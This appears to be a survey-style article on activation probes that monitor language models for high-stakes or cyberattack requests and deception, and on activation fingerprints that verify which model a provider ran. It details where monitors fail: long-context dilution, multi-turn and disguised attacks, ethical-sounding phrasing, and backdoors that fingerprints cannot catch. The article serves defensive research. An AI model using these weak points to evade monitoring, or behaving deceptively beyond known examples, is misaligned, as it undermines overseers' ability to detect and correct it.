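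An average can also hide large losses in a few categories. If accuracy falls by 5 percentage points on a dataset with 100 equally common categories, every category might have lost 5 points, or five might have gone from perfect to zero. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to track how unevenly accuracy was spread over categories as they dropped units. They found that the losses fell heavily on a few categories, and that with very few units the probe gave nearly the same answer for every image. Average accuracy is even less informative about a behaviour so rare that it hardly appears in the test data.

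When units are removed, the ability to generate text is much harder to preserve than the ability to assign a label. Takeshita and colleagues removed either the first or the last half, rather than a random half, of the last hidden vector in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the step that converts it into scores for the next token. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 68 to about 58 per cent and Qwen's from 72 to 71. On school mathematics problems that require a worked solution, accuracy fell from about 76 per cent for both models to about 1 per cent for Llama and between 1 and 5 per cent for Qwen.

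Small errors probably add up over a long answer. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of choosing an acceptable token at each step, and one bad token ruins the answer, a 100-token answer succeeds only 0.6 per cent of the time. But the collapse may exaggerate how much information the missing half contained, because the researchers cut the output weights to fit the smaller vector without retraining them. A probe, by contrast, is trained to make the best use of whichever units it gets.

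The results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, are not evidence that the halved models could still read. Both models kept nearly all of their original score when halved, but each halved model scored exactly 50.07 per cent, whichever half was missing. A model that never answered any question would get the same score, because 50.07 per cent of the questions in the standard evaluation set have no answer.

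Almost all of these experiments take units from one layer at a time, usually a layer that already summarises the input. A text embedding is an encoder's final output, and the penultimate layer of an image classifier must contain nearly all the information used to compute the outputs. Arani and colleagues also tested earlier layers of their digit classifiers, and Nanda and colleagues found diffused redundancy in the middle layers of ResNet50. Nanda and colleagues also describe a 2020 study of two language models that pooled units from every layer and needed only a small subset of them. But those units were selected as the most useful for each task, so the study doesn't show how well a random sample from the whole network would have worked.

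## Activation probes that monitor language models

The probes on random subsets of units had to label only one photograph or one short text at a time. A monitor has to turn the activations from a whole conversation, which may run to a million tokens, into a decision about whether to raise an alarm. A company could have a second language model read every conversation, but that can double the running cost. A probe adds very little cost because the first model has already computed the activations that the probe reads.

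### From activations to an alarm

The builder first picks a layer, usually by training probes at many layers and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. The builder then chooses which token positions the probe reads. A probe that reads only the last position has one vector, while a probe that reads every position has one per token and must pool them into a single score.

Write aₛ for the residual-stream vector at token s, and S for the number of tokens. A linear probe has one list of weights, θ, and the weighted sum of the coordinates, θ·aₛ, is the token's score. The simplest way to pool these scores is to average them:

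score = (1/S) · Σₛ θ·aₛ

An attention probe has two lists of weights. One, θ_v, gives each token a score as before. The other, θ_q, determines how much that token counts:

wₛ = exp(θ_q·aₛ) / Σₜ exp(θ_q·aₜ)

score = Σₛ wₛ · (θ_v·aₛ)

The wₛ add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average in which a word like "launder" can count for more than "the". Training adjusts the weights until conversations with the label tend to score high and the others low.

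Other probes take the highest token score, or the highest average score within a short sliding window. The choice matters most for long texts. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten consecutive tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm goes off when the combined score is above 0. In the attention probe, let θ_q·a be 3 for the high-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest.

| Pooling | Request in a 20-token text | In 1,000 tokens | In a million tokens | Harmless million tokens, one of which scores 5 |
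|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.7 | 0.01 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest token | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

Averaging a probe's scores over the whole text dilutes the signal from a short request, even when the average uses attention weights. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this, but one odd token in a million is enough to trigger an alert.

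The last step is to set the threshold, which trades missed cases against false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, because nearly all traffic is harmless. An earlier version of the formula gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With it, their preferred design flagged 0.2 per cent of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7 per cent, but missed 17 per cent of short attacks instead of 9 per cent.

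### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes that flag conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as a request for urgent medical advice. The probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, which the researchers chose by cross-validation. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on data from six sources, including doctors' notes, chatbot conversations and social media posts about mental health.

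At each token, the probe reads the 8,192 coordinates of one layer's residual stream, which are 1.25 per cent of the model's residual-stream numbers at that position. Their number equals 0.36 per cent of the 2,293,760 feed-forward units that the model computes there. These shares do not depend on the length of the text, because the probe reads every position. For a 1,000-token conversation, an attention probe reads about 8.2 million numbers, reduces them to two per token, and combines those into a single score.

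The probe's score predicts one label but does not reconstruct the model's input-output map. Two conversations with the same score can receive completely different replies, and the score contains almost no information about those replies. An operator who wants to detect something else needs another probe with its own training data. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this leaves blind spots for risks the operator has not anticipated.

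The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The attention probe averaged 0.916 across the six test sets, and similar probes on two smaller models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.913 and 0.887. Probes that averaged over all the tokens, with or without attention weights, did best. A probe on the last token alone did consistently worse, even though the activations at that position can depend on the whole text.

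A probe with an AUROC of 0.916 can still miss most high-stakes conversations when false alarms must be rare. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor they tested caught 55 per cent. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, 100,000 conversations would include 100 high-stakes ones, and the probe would catch 43 of them while wrongly flagging about 1,000 others.

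The researchers therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter and having a larger model check the uncertain cases. The probe uses little enough computation for this role. They estimate that the attention probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 24 billion for a separate monitor with 12 billion parameters.

Some of the errors came from individual words. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also gave lower scores to dangerous requests that came with ethical-sounding language or followed a harmless request. The labels are uncertain too, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 87 per cent of a sample and with each other on 78 per cent.

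### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble questions that security staff and students ask every day. The probes read one layer from the middle of the model. The researchers trained them on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much.

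They then tested the probes on inputs that differed from the training data. The long-context test placed a harmful request before, after or within a large body of ordinary code. Other tests used conversations that became malicious over several turns, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. The table gives the error rates as percentages.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
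|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

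The ordinary attention probe missed a tenth of the short attacks and nearly nine-tenths of the long ones, because of the dilution shown in the worked example. The MultiMax probe scores each token with several lists of weights and adds up the highest score from each list. It missed almost no long attacks but raised many more false alarms, and a version with twice as many lists flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. The rolling attention probe takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

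One of these repairs changed how the probe combined activations, and the other changed its training examples. Neither involved reading more of the model. The probe read the same layer at every token, so it had far more activations to work with on the long prompts, where it failed, than on the short prompts, where it did well.

Better pooling helped much less with disguised attacks, and the selected probe still missed 42 per cent of them. Gemini missed about half as many, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe. Combining the two gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. In this setup, the probe decided the clear cases and passed fewer than a tenth of the prompts to Gemini. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini services.

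### One layer or several

The choice of layer matters a lot up to the middle of a model and less after that. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to predict which prompts would derail the responses of a 70-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87.

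In a control experiment, a probe on a model with 1 billion parameters, which had never produced the responses in question, scored 0.72 on the same prompts. Much of the larger model's score may therefore come from the prompts' ambiguity, which any competent model represents.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar pattern for the sentiment of film reviews. Probes at the end of the prompt were about 75 per cent accurate at an early layer and about 90 per cent accurate at three later ones. Token position mattered nearly as much as layer. Averaged over the four layers, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87 per cent at the end of the prompt to 75 per cent at the twentieth generated token.

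In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all the layers joined together performed about as well as one on a single layer four-fifths of the way through the model. With a small neural network as the probe, the single layer did better. More inputs give the probe more weights to learn from the same examples, so it can more easily fit noise in the training data. Neighbouring layers also contain much of the same information, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

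*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a somewhat different result. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so it has to recover much more than one label. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the oracle's benchmark score by 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. The paper still recommends a single well-chosen layer, saying that it gives most of the benefit and that reading several slows training.

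Reading a single layer also takes less storage. Kramár and colleagues saved their activations to disk so that they could quickly try many probe designs, and the storage and loading time would have grown in proportion to the number of layers. They did not compare their probes with ones that read every layer, such as those in the concurrent project *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so the best design for a deployed monitor is still unknown.

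### A few units out of hundreds of thousands

Researchers have also trained probes that read much less than one layer. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used k-sparse probes, which read at most k feed-forward units, to detect more than 100 features of text in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A single unit in a middle layer was enough to detect some features, such as whether a text is Python code. In early layers, most units responded to many unrelated things, and probes could detect a feature only by combining several units. This happens when a model represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Larger models needed fewer units per feature on average, but the trend varied from feature to feature.

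Newer studies apply the method to labels a monitor might need. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tried to predict whether a model was about to hallucinate, meaning state something false as fact. They read feed-forward units at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They ranked units across all layers by how much their activity differed before true and false answers, then trained linear probes on the highest-ranked units.

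On quiz questions from a different dataset, a probe reading 16 selected units did slightly better than one reading all the coordinates of the last layer's residual stream. Accuracy peaked at 256 or 512 units. Llama-3-8B, one of the three models, has about 459,000 feed-forward units.

To find those 16 units, the researchers had to record every feed-forward unit on 8,000 labelled answers and then rank the units. An observer who can't do that has to choose units at random, which the study also tested. The table gives each probe's AUROC on the dataset used for the ranking. In each column, all four probes read the same number of units, which is 4,096 for Llama.

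| What the probe reads | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, last layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Highest-ranked feed-forward units | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random feed-forward units from all layers | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked feed-forward units | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random units did best, probably because they are more varied than the highest-ranked units, which repeat one another. They were drawn at random from across the depth of the network, which most of the experiments on random subsets of a layer did not attempt, and for Llama they made up about 0.9 per cent of the feed-forward units at one position. The advantage over the residual stream is less impressive than it looks, because the residual stream was read at the last layer, which is not the best layer to read. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues used small neural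 networks as probes and chose the best layer for the residual stream, the gap on the quiz questions was at most 0.01 for selected units taken from no deeper than that layer.

On the quiz questions, probes that read selected units beat probes that read random units from the same layers at every size from 4 to 256 units, though the advantage shrank as the number of units grew. On a second dataset, about common misconceptions, selection didn't help at all for one of the three models.

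When one small set of units works, others usually do too. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined 22 units selected in this way from Gemma 3 4B and found that 19 were strongly correlated with other units. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave only moderately stable results. The selection can be much more stable for other labels. In BERT, an older text encoder, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found 45 to 62 units that its method repeatedly selected for recognising machine-written text. Those units alone, less than 0.7 per cent of the 9,216 available, gave 86 to 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 to 99 per cent for the full probe.

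### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its designers hope that each feature represents a recognisable concept. If so, a probe trained on a few features should need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar inputs than one trained on thousands of raw coordinates.

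Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on sparse autoencoder features using 113 datasets with two labels each, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they ranked the features by the difference in average activity between the two labels and trained a probe on the top k. Accuracy rose with k, so a probe on 128 features generally did better than one on 16.

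They then tested whether adding these probes would help a practitioner who already had five ordinary methods. For each dataset, they picked whichever method did best on validation data. The new probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered average test accuracy. The probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On inputs that differed from the training data, they often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

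One of these tests was to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. The eight features with the largest differences included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments, which presumably correlated with the label by chance. A probe using only the most relevant feature did better than one using all eight.

Even a probe on one autoencoder feature requires recording the layer's whole vector, because the autoencoder computes each feature as a weighted sum of every coordinate. The same is true of principal component analysis.

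### Examples as the tighter limit

An activation probe's accuracy levels off with more training examples, as a decoder's accuracy in mouse cortex does with more neurons. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) measured where the probe's accuracy levels off. The probes used activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that followed the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and the test data consisted of 14 separate datasets.

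To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L and U are the levels where the curve starts and ends, and k sets its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

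The reason was coverage, meaning how well examples of one kind prepare the probe for other kinds. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test data, the probe needed only about 7 to 11 of them to achieve half the gain for all three labels. But a reply can fail to follow an instruction in many ways, such as refusing needlessly or repeating an earlier answer after the user supplies a new document. Training the probe to spot one of these failures helped much less with the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.80 for instruction-following.

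Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb for how many mixed examples replace one example of the right kind:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC on kinds the probe was not trained on. If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. If T is 0.5, training on one kind does not help the probe classify the others, and R equals K. For instruction-following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the rule gives an R of 3, while the measured value was about 5. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value in 20 of the 27 cases tested, so it is useful for planning but not for precise budgets.

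The same study contains good evidence that training examples limit these probes more than the number of units observed does. When Checkervarty trained the same type of probe on real conversations from the test sources and tested it on others held back from training, the AUROC was about 0.98 for all three labels. With 590 generated examples, the instruction probes reached only 0.71 to 0.93, depending on which model wrote the examples, and less when that model had no information about what kinds of conversation to cover. Reading more layers could hardly have closed that gap, because one layer already held nearly all the information needed.

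In the other monitoring studies, changing the training data also improved the probes. Adding long prompts cut the Gemini attention probe's miss rate on long contexts from 88 to 1 per cent, though the probe still read the same units. McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probe by adding 32 examples from the setting where they tested it.

More training examples cannot improve a probe if the activations lack the information it needs. On Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model Checkervarty tested, no amount of generated data produced a useful instruction-following probe. When a model is large enough to represent the label and the probe reads a suitable layer, the number of units observed seldom limits the probe's performance.

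Builders may have very few examples of the behaviours that worry them most. If a model rarely deceives its users, for example, they might have thousands of examples of honesty and only a few of deception. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) simulated this with spam emails and with dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

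Using all the negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared. Having another language model write one or two variations on each real spam email helped about as much as doubling the number of real spam emails, but ten or twenty variations each made the probes worse. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, although the trend was uneven.

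These results fit Checkervarty's. Seven to eleven balanced examples of the right kind include about four or five positive ones, so a handful of positive examples can be enough when the cases to be detected resemble them, as spam emails mostly do. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text-message spam, the extra negative examples raised the AUROC by only 0.01 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

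A deceptive model could behave in ways that none of the known examples cover, and generated examples may not cover them either. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that some of their generated emails were nearly identical. They add that if only the dangerous model itself can produce new examples of a dangerous behaviour, its developers would have no easy way to check whether those examples were realistic or varied.

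## Short activation fingerprints that check which model ran

A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the customer paid for, or by running the right model at lower precision (storing its numbers in fewer bits). Liu (2026) notes in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* that a user can't tell a 70-billion-parameter model from one a tenth the size if the smaller one answers that user's questions well.

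Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored one model hosted by several companies and found that its stability differed substantially from host to host.

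Inspectors verifying an international agreement would face a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a country that declares what its computers ran, and an inspector who checks that rerunning the same workload gives the claimed results.

An activation fingerprint is a short record of a model's activations that the provider saves during the run. A verifier later uses it only to check whether somebody changed the computation.

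### Rerunning the text

The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, including its weights. The provider generates an answer and saves a fingerprint at some or all token positions. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the trusted copy, computes the fingerprint at the same positions, and raises an alarm if the two fingerprints differ by more than a threshold. The threshold comes from honest runs, which show how much difference to expect from rounding.

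The rerun is faster because the verifier already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel, whereas the original model had to generate them one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model partly on text generated by untrusted computers, reports checking this text up to 100 times faster than it was generated. The verifier can reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of answers. If a provider cheats on 5 per cent of answers and each check is reliable, the chance that 100 random checks find no cheating is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

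### The largest values in the last layer

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues introduced in 2025 to detect a changed model, prompt or precision. TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and their positions.

It stores them as a polynomial with 128 coefficients, which can pass through 128 points. Each point's horizontal coordinate is a position and its vertical coordinate is the value there, so the coefficients encode both. At 2 bytes per coefficient, the polynomial takes 256 bytes, or 8 bytes per token if it covers 32 tokens. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own largest values and compares the results with those values.

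Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect small changes, such as lower precision, when it uses a single threshold for all models. When they fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens, so the fingerprint seems to contain enough information to detect such changes.

### A random projection of the whole layer

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Activation-DiFR, records a few random weighted sums of all the activations instead of recording the largest activations. The provider and the verifier generate the same random weights from a shared seed, and the verifier measures the distance between the provider's sums and its own.

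Suppose a layer has six units, and the fingerprint consists of two weighted sums of their activations, with every weight either +1 or −1. The signs are (+, −, +, +, −, −) for the first sum and (−, +, +, +, −, +) for the second.

| Source | Activations | Two sums | Distance from the verifier's sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's copy | (2, −1, 0, 3, 1, −2) | (7, −3) | 0 |
| Honest provider, with rounding noise | (2.01, −1, 0.01, 2.99, 1, −2) | (7.01, −3.01) | 0.014 |
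| Substitute model | (1.6, −0.7, 0.5, 2.6, 1.3, −2.4) | (6.5, −2.9) | 0.51 |

A threshold of 0.1 separates the honest provider from the substitute. Two sums can still miss a change if its effects cancel in both, as happens in this example when the same amount is added to the first two units. With random weights, such cancellation is unlikely, and each extra sum makes it even less likely.

Both methods save storage, but the provider still has to read the whole layer. A provider running a model that needs less computation would also have to run the promised model to forge a fingerprint, so it would save no computation.

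### Why a few numbers are enough

Checking needs fewer numbers than decoding because the verifier knows what to expect. The two sums from the substitute, 6.5 and −2.9, are useless for working out its six activations, since infinitely many sets of six numbers give the same sums. A probe has a different problem, because it has to recognise a label in texts it has never seen. The verifier has the text and the weights, so it can predict every activation up to rounding, and it only has to decide between two hypotheses:

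- The provider ran the promised model, and the records differ only because of numerical noise.
- The provider ran something else, and they differ by more.

In the reaching experiments, a recording had to preserve the distances between all the activity patterns at once, but the verifier compares only one pair of patterns at a time. It can also tolerate a large error in the distance, as long as the substitute's pattern still differs by more than noise would produce.

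An idealised calculation shows how quickly this becomes easy. It assumes that noise moves the activation vector by a fixed length, a substitute model moves it by some multiple of that length, and the weights are random and normally distributed. If the threshold is set so that 1 per cent of honest tokens raise an alarm, the verifier misses the following share of substituted tokens.

| Sums recorded | Change 1.5 times the noise | 3 times | 10 times |
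|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 40% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 65% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 32 | 15% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The calculation does not depend on the layer's width, so the results would be the same for 4,000 units or 40,000. Recovering an arbitrary activation vector exactly would take as many sums as units.

### Detection and false alarms

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts. Their honest runs used different types of chip and different ways of dividing the work, and the altered runs each changed one setting. One alteration reduced the weights from 16 bits to 4. A subtler one stored the attention cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens, in 8 bits. Another raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 1.0 to 1.1.

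The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The score is the AUROC restricted to thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
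| 16 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.51 |

Four tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights perfectly in this test. The verifier could not detect the temperature change however many tokens it checked, because temperature affects only the choice of the next token, after the model has computed its activations.

Karvonen and colleagues also built a version that uses only the output text and a shared random seed. On the same model, it needed about 1,000 tokens to detect the 4-bit weights and 10,000 to detect the 8-bit cache. The model with 4-bit weights still chose the expected token 93 per cent of the time, so a matching token is very weak evidence that the expected model ran. Activations differ slightly even when the tokens match.

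The fingerprints can be very small, partly because the provider doesn't need to save one at every token. The next table gives the bytes per token needed to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of at least 0.999.

| Model and chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same type of chip on both sides | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of chip on both sides | 0.28 | 0.56 |
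| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of chip | 7.25 | 32 |

For Llama, 0.31 bytes per token comes to 10 bytes for a 32-token passage. Storing all 4,096 coordinates of one layer for the same passage would take about 262,000 bytes.

### Fixing the record in advance

A provider can cheat more easily if the verifier asks for the fingerprint after the answer has arrived. Liu describes an earlier scheme with this weakness, in which a provider could serve customers from a cheap model and run the promised one only when a verifier asked. To prevent this, the provider publishes a commitment with each answer, a short code that would reveal any later change to the record.

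In Liu's method, the provider commits to the 32 most active sparse-autoencoder features at each position in one layer. The verifier picks random positions and compares the features there with reference values from a library of 96 test prompts. This adds 224 bytes to each request. The method rejected all 17 substitutes tested, including smaller models from the same family and models trained to imitate the promised model's features. It raised no false alarms in 112 honest runs, but Liu set the threshold at the highest score among those runs, so no false alarm was possible. Even with an independently set threshold, 112 runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.6 per cent. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters.

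Other successors avoid rerunning the whole model. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, have the provider commit to the residual stream after every layer, at a cost of 2 bytes per token. The verifier chooses some layers, samples individual values from them, and recomputes each from the weights and the committed inputs. If the provider altered one layer, the chance that it escapes is at most about

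1 − p · (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)

where p is the chance that the verifier checks that layer, ρ is the share of its values that are wrong, and k is the number of values sampled. When the verifier is certain to check the layer and every value is wrong, one value is enough. If only 1 per cent are wrong, a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 300. Random sampling of single units therefore works well for changes that spread across a layer and poorly for sparse ones, as it did for activity patterns in motor cortex.

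In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the verifier instead follows a random path from an output unit back to the input. At each unit, it checks that the claimed activation follows from the weights and the claimed activations of the units that feed it.

Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96 per cent of attacks on a 13-billion-parameter model, while TOPLOC detected 83 per cent. The two methods did about equally well on TOPLOC's own tests, but TOPLOC more often missed noise added inside the model and small edits to the prompt. These percentages warrant some caution because Baser and colleagues designed the extra attacks, and because they report a detection rate of zero for complete last-layer activations, which they elsewhere call a high-accuracy upper bound.

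The criticism of reading only the last layer is still reasonable, but its importance depends on the verifier's purpose. The last hidden vector determines the scores for the next token, so a change that leaves this vector almost intact hardly affects the answer. Such a change might not matter to a customer, but it would matter to an inspector who needs to know exactly what ran.

### Noise and small changes

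Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and always output the highest-scoring token at each step, yet produced 80 different answers.

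This noise limits what a fingerprint can detect. When the provider and verifier ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on different chips, Activation-DiFR needed about 26 times as many bytes to detect the 8-bit cache. One standard software package caused about as much deviation in this model as the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. The verifier has to set a limit on deviation, and any alteration that stays within it will pass.

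A mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. Using the text-only method, Karvonen and colleagues compared five public services running Llama-3.1-8B with their own copy. One matched closely, and another behaved like the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference.

Such ambiguity is a serious problem for a treaty. *A system overview for near term low trust ии compute*, a working draft on verification between rival states, suggests recording projections or hashes of activations because slightly different workloads can produce the same text. It warns that a failed check could come from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the checking software. Inspectors can miss cheating if they dismiss anomalies as faults, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation.

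### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the text and fingerprint are consistent with the promised model, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could produce an answer another way, then run the promised model over it and save a valid fingerprint. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops cryptographic proofs for models with up to 70 billion parameters, similarly distinguishes proving that a replay is correct from proving that the original run took place. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the activation check with the text-only check, which tests how the provider chose each token.

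Customers of a model with secret weights can't run either check themselves, but they can compare outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks a service for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, and uses the frequency of each answer as the fingerprint.

The verifier also can't use a fingerprint to judge whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. The promised model, run at the promised precision, will pass the check even while explaining how to carry out a cyberattack. If its developer trained a backdoor into the weights, the verifier's copy will contain the same backdoor, and the two records will match.

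## Whether transformers meet the conditions of the neuroscience results

A verifier who checks an activation fingerprint has the model's weights. Given the weights, the residual stream at one layer, read at every token position, exactly determines everything the model computes afterwards for that text. A recording from a patch of cortex doesn't determine later activity in this way. The neuroscience results are statistical, and they depend on how the observer samples the units and how activity spreads over them. A transformer meets some of the conditions these results require and clearly fails others.

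### What one layer fixes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the equations for the Llama family of models. Write H for the table of residual-stream vectors, with one row per token. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and block number i updates the table by

H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(norm(H_i))

F_i is a function that the weights determine, and "norm" rescales every row to a standard length. After the last block, the model computes its scores for the next token as

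scores = norm(H_last) · W

where W is a fixed matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary.

Only H_i on the right-hand side of the first equation depends on the text's content. Anyone who has the weights and H_i can therefore compute H_{i+1}, then H_{i+2}, and so on up to the scores. The feed-forward units of later layers add no information, because they are intermediate steps in this calculation.

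Reconstructing the output from most layers requires every token's row, because a later attention block may still move information from an early token to the last one. After the last block, no attention remains, so the last token's row alone determines the probability of every possible next token. In Llama-3.3-70B, that row contains 8,192 numbers. At an earlier layer, the rows for a 1,000-token text contain about 8.2 million numbers, compared with 2.3 billion feed-forward activations. However, the calculation requires every coordinate, and a random half of them would not be enough.

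It also covers only the next token. Once the software has picked that token, the model processes it from the first layer upwards, and the attention block in each layer uses the earlier tokens' vectors at that layer. Someone who saved only the layer 40 vectors doesn't have the ones that the attention blocks need in layers 1 to 39.

One layer's activations can be used to recover the network's other activations by first recovering the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, and that ordinary training does not change this. Their algorithm uses one layer's full table of vectors, with one row per token. The first row depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until the computed row matches the saved one, then repeats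 this for each later row. On GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

No efficient method yet recovers the text from the final vector alone, and for long texts rounding makes recovery impossible in general. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 coordinates, which hold 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so one vector can distinguish all possible texts only up to about 3,900 tokens. Beyond that length, some texts must share a vector.

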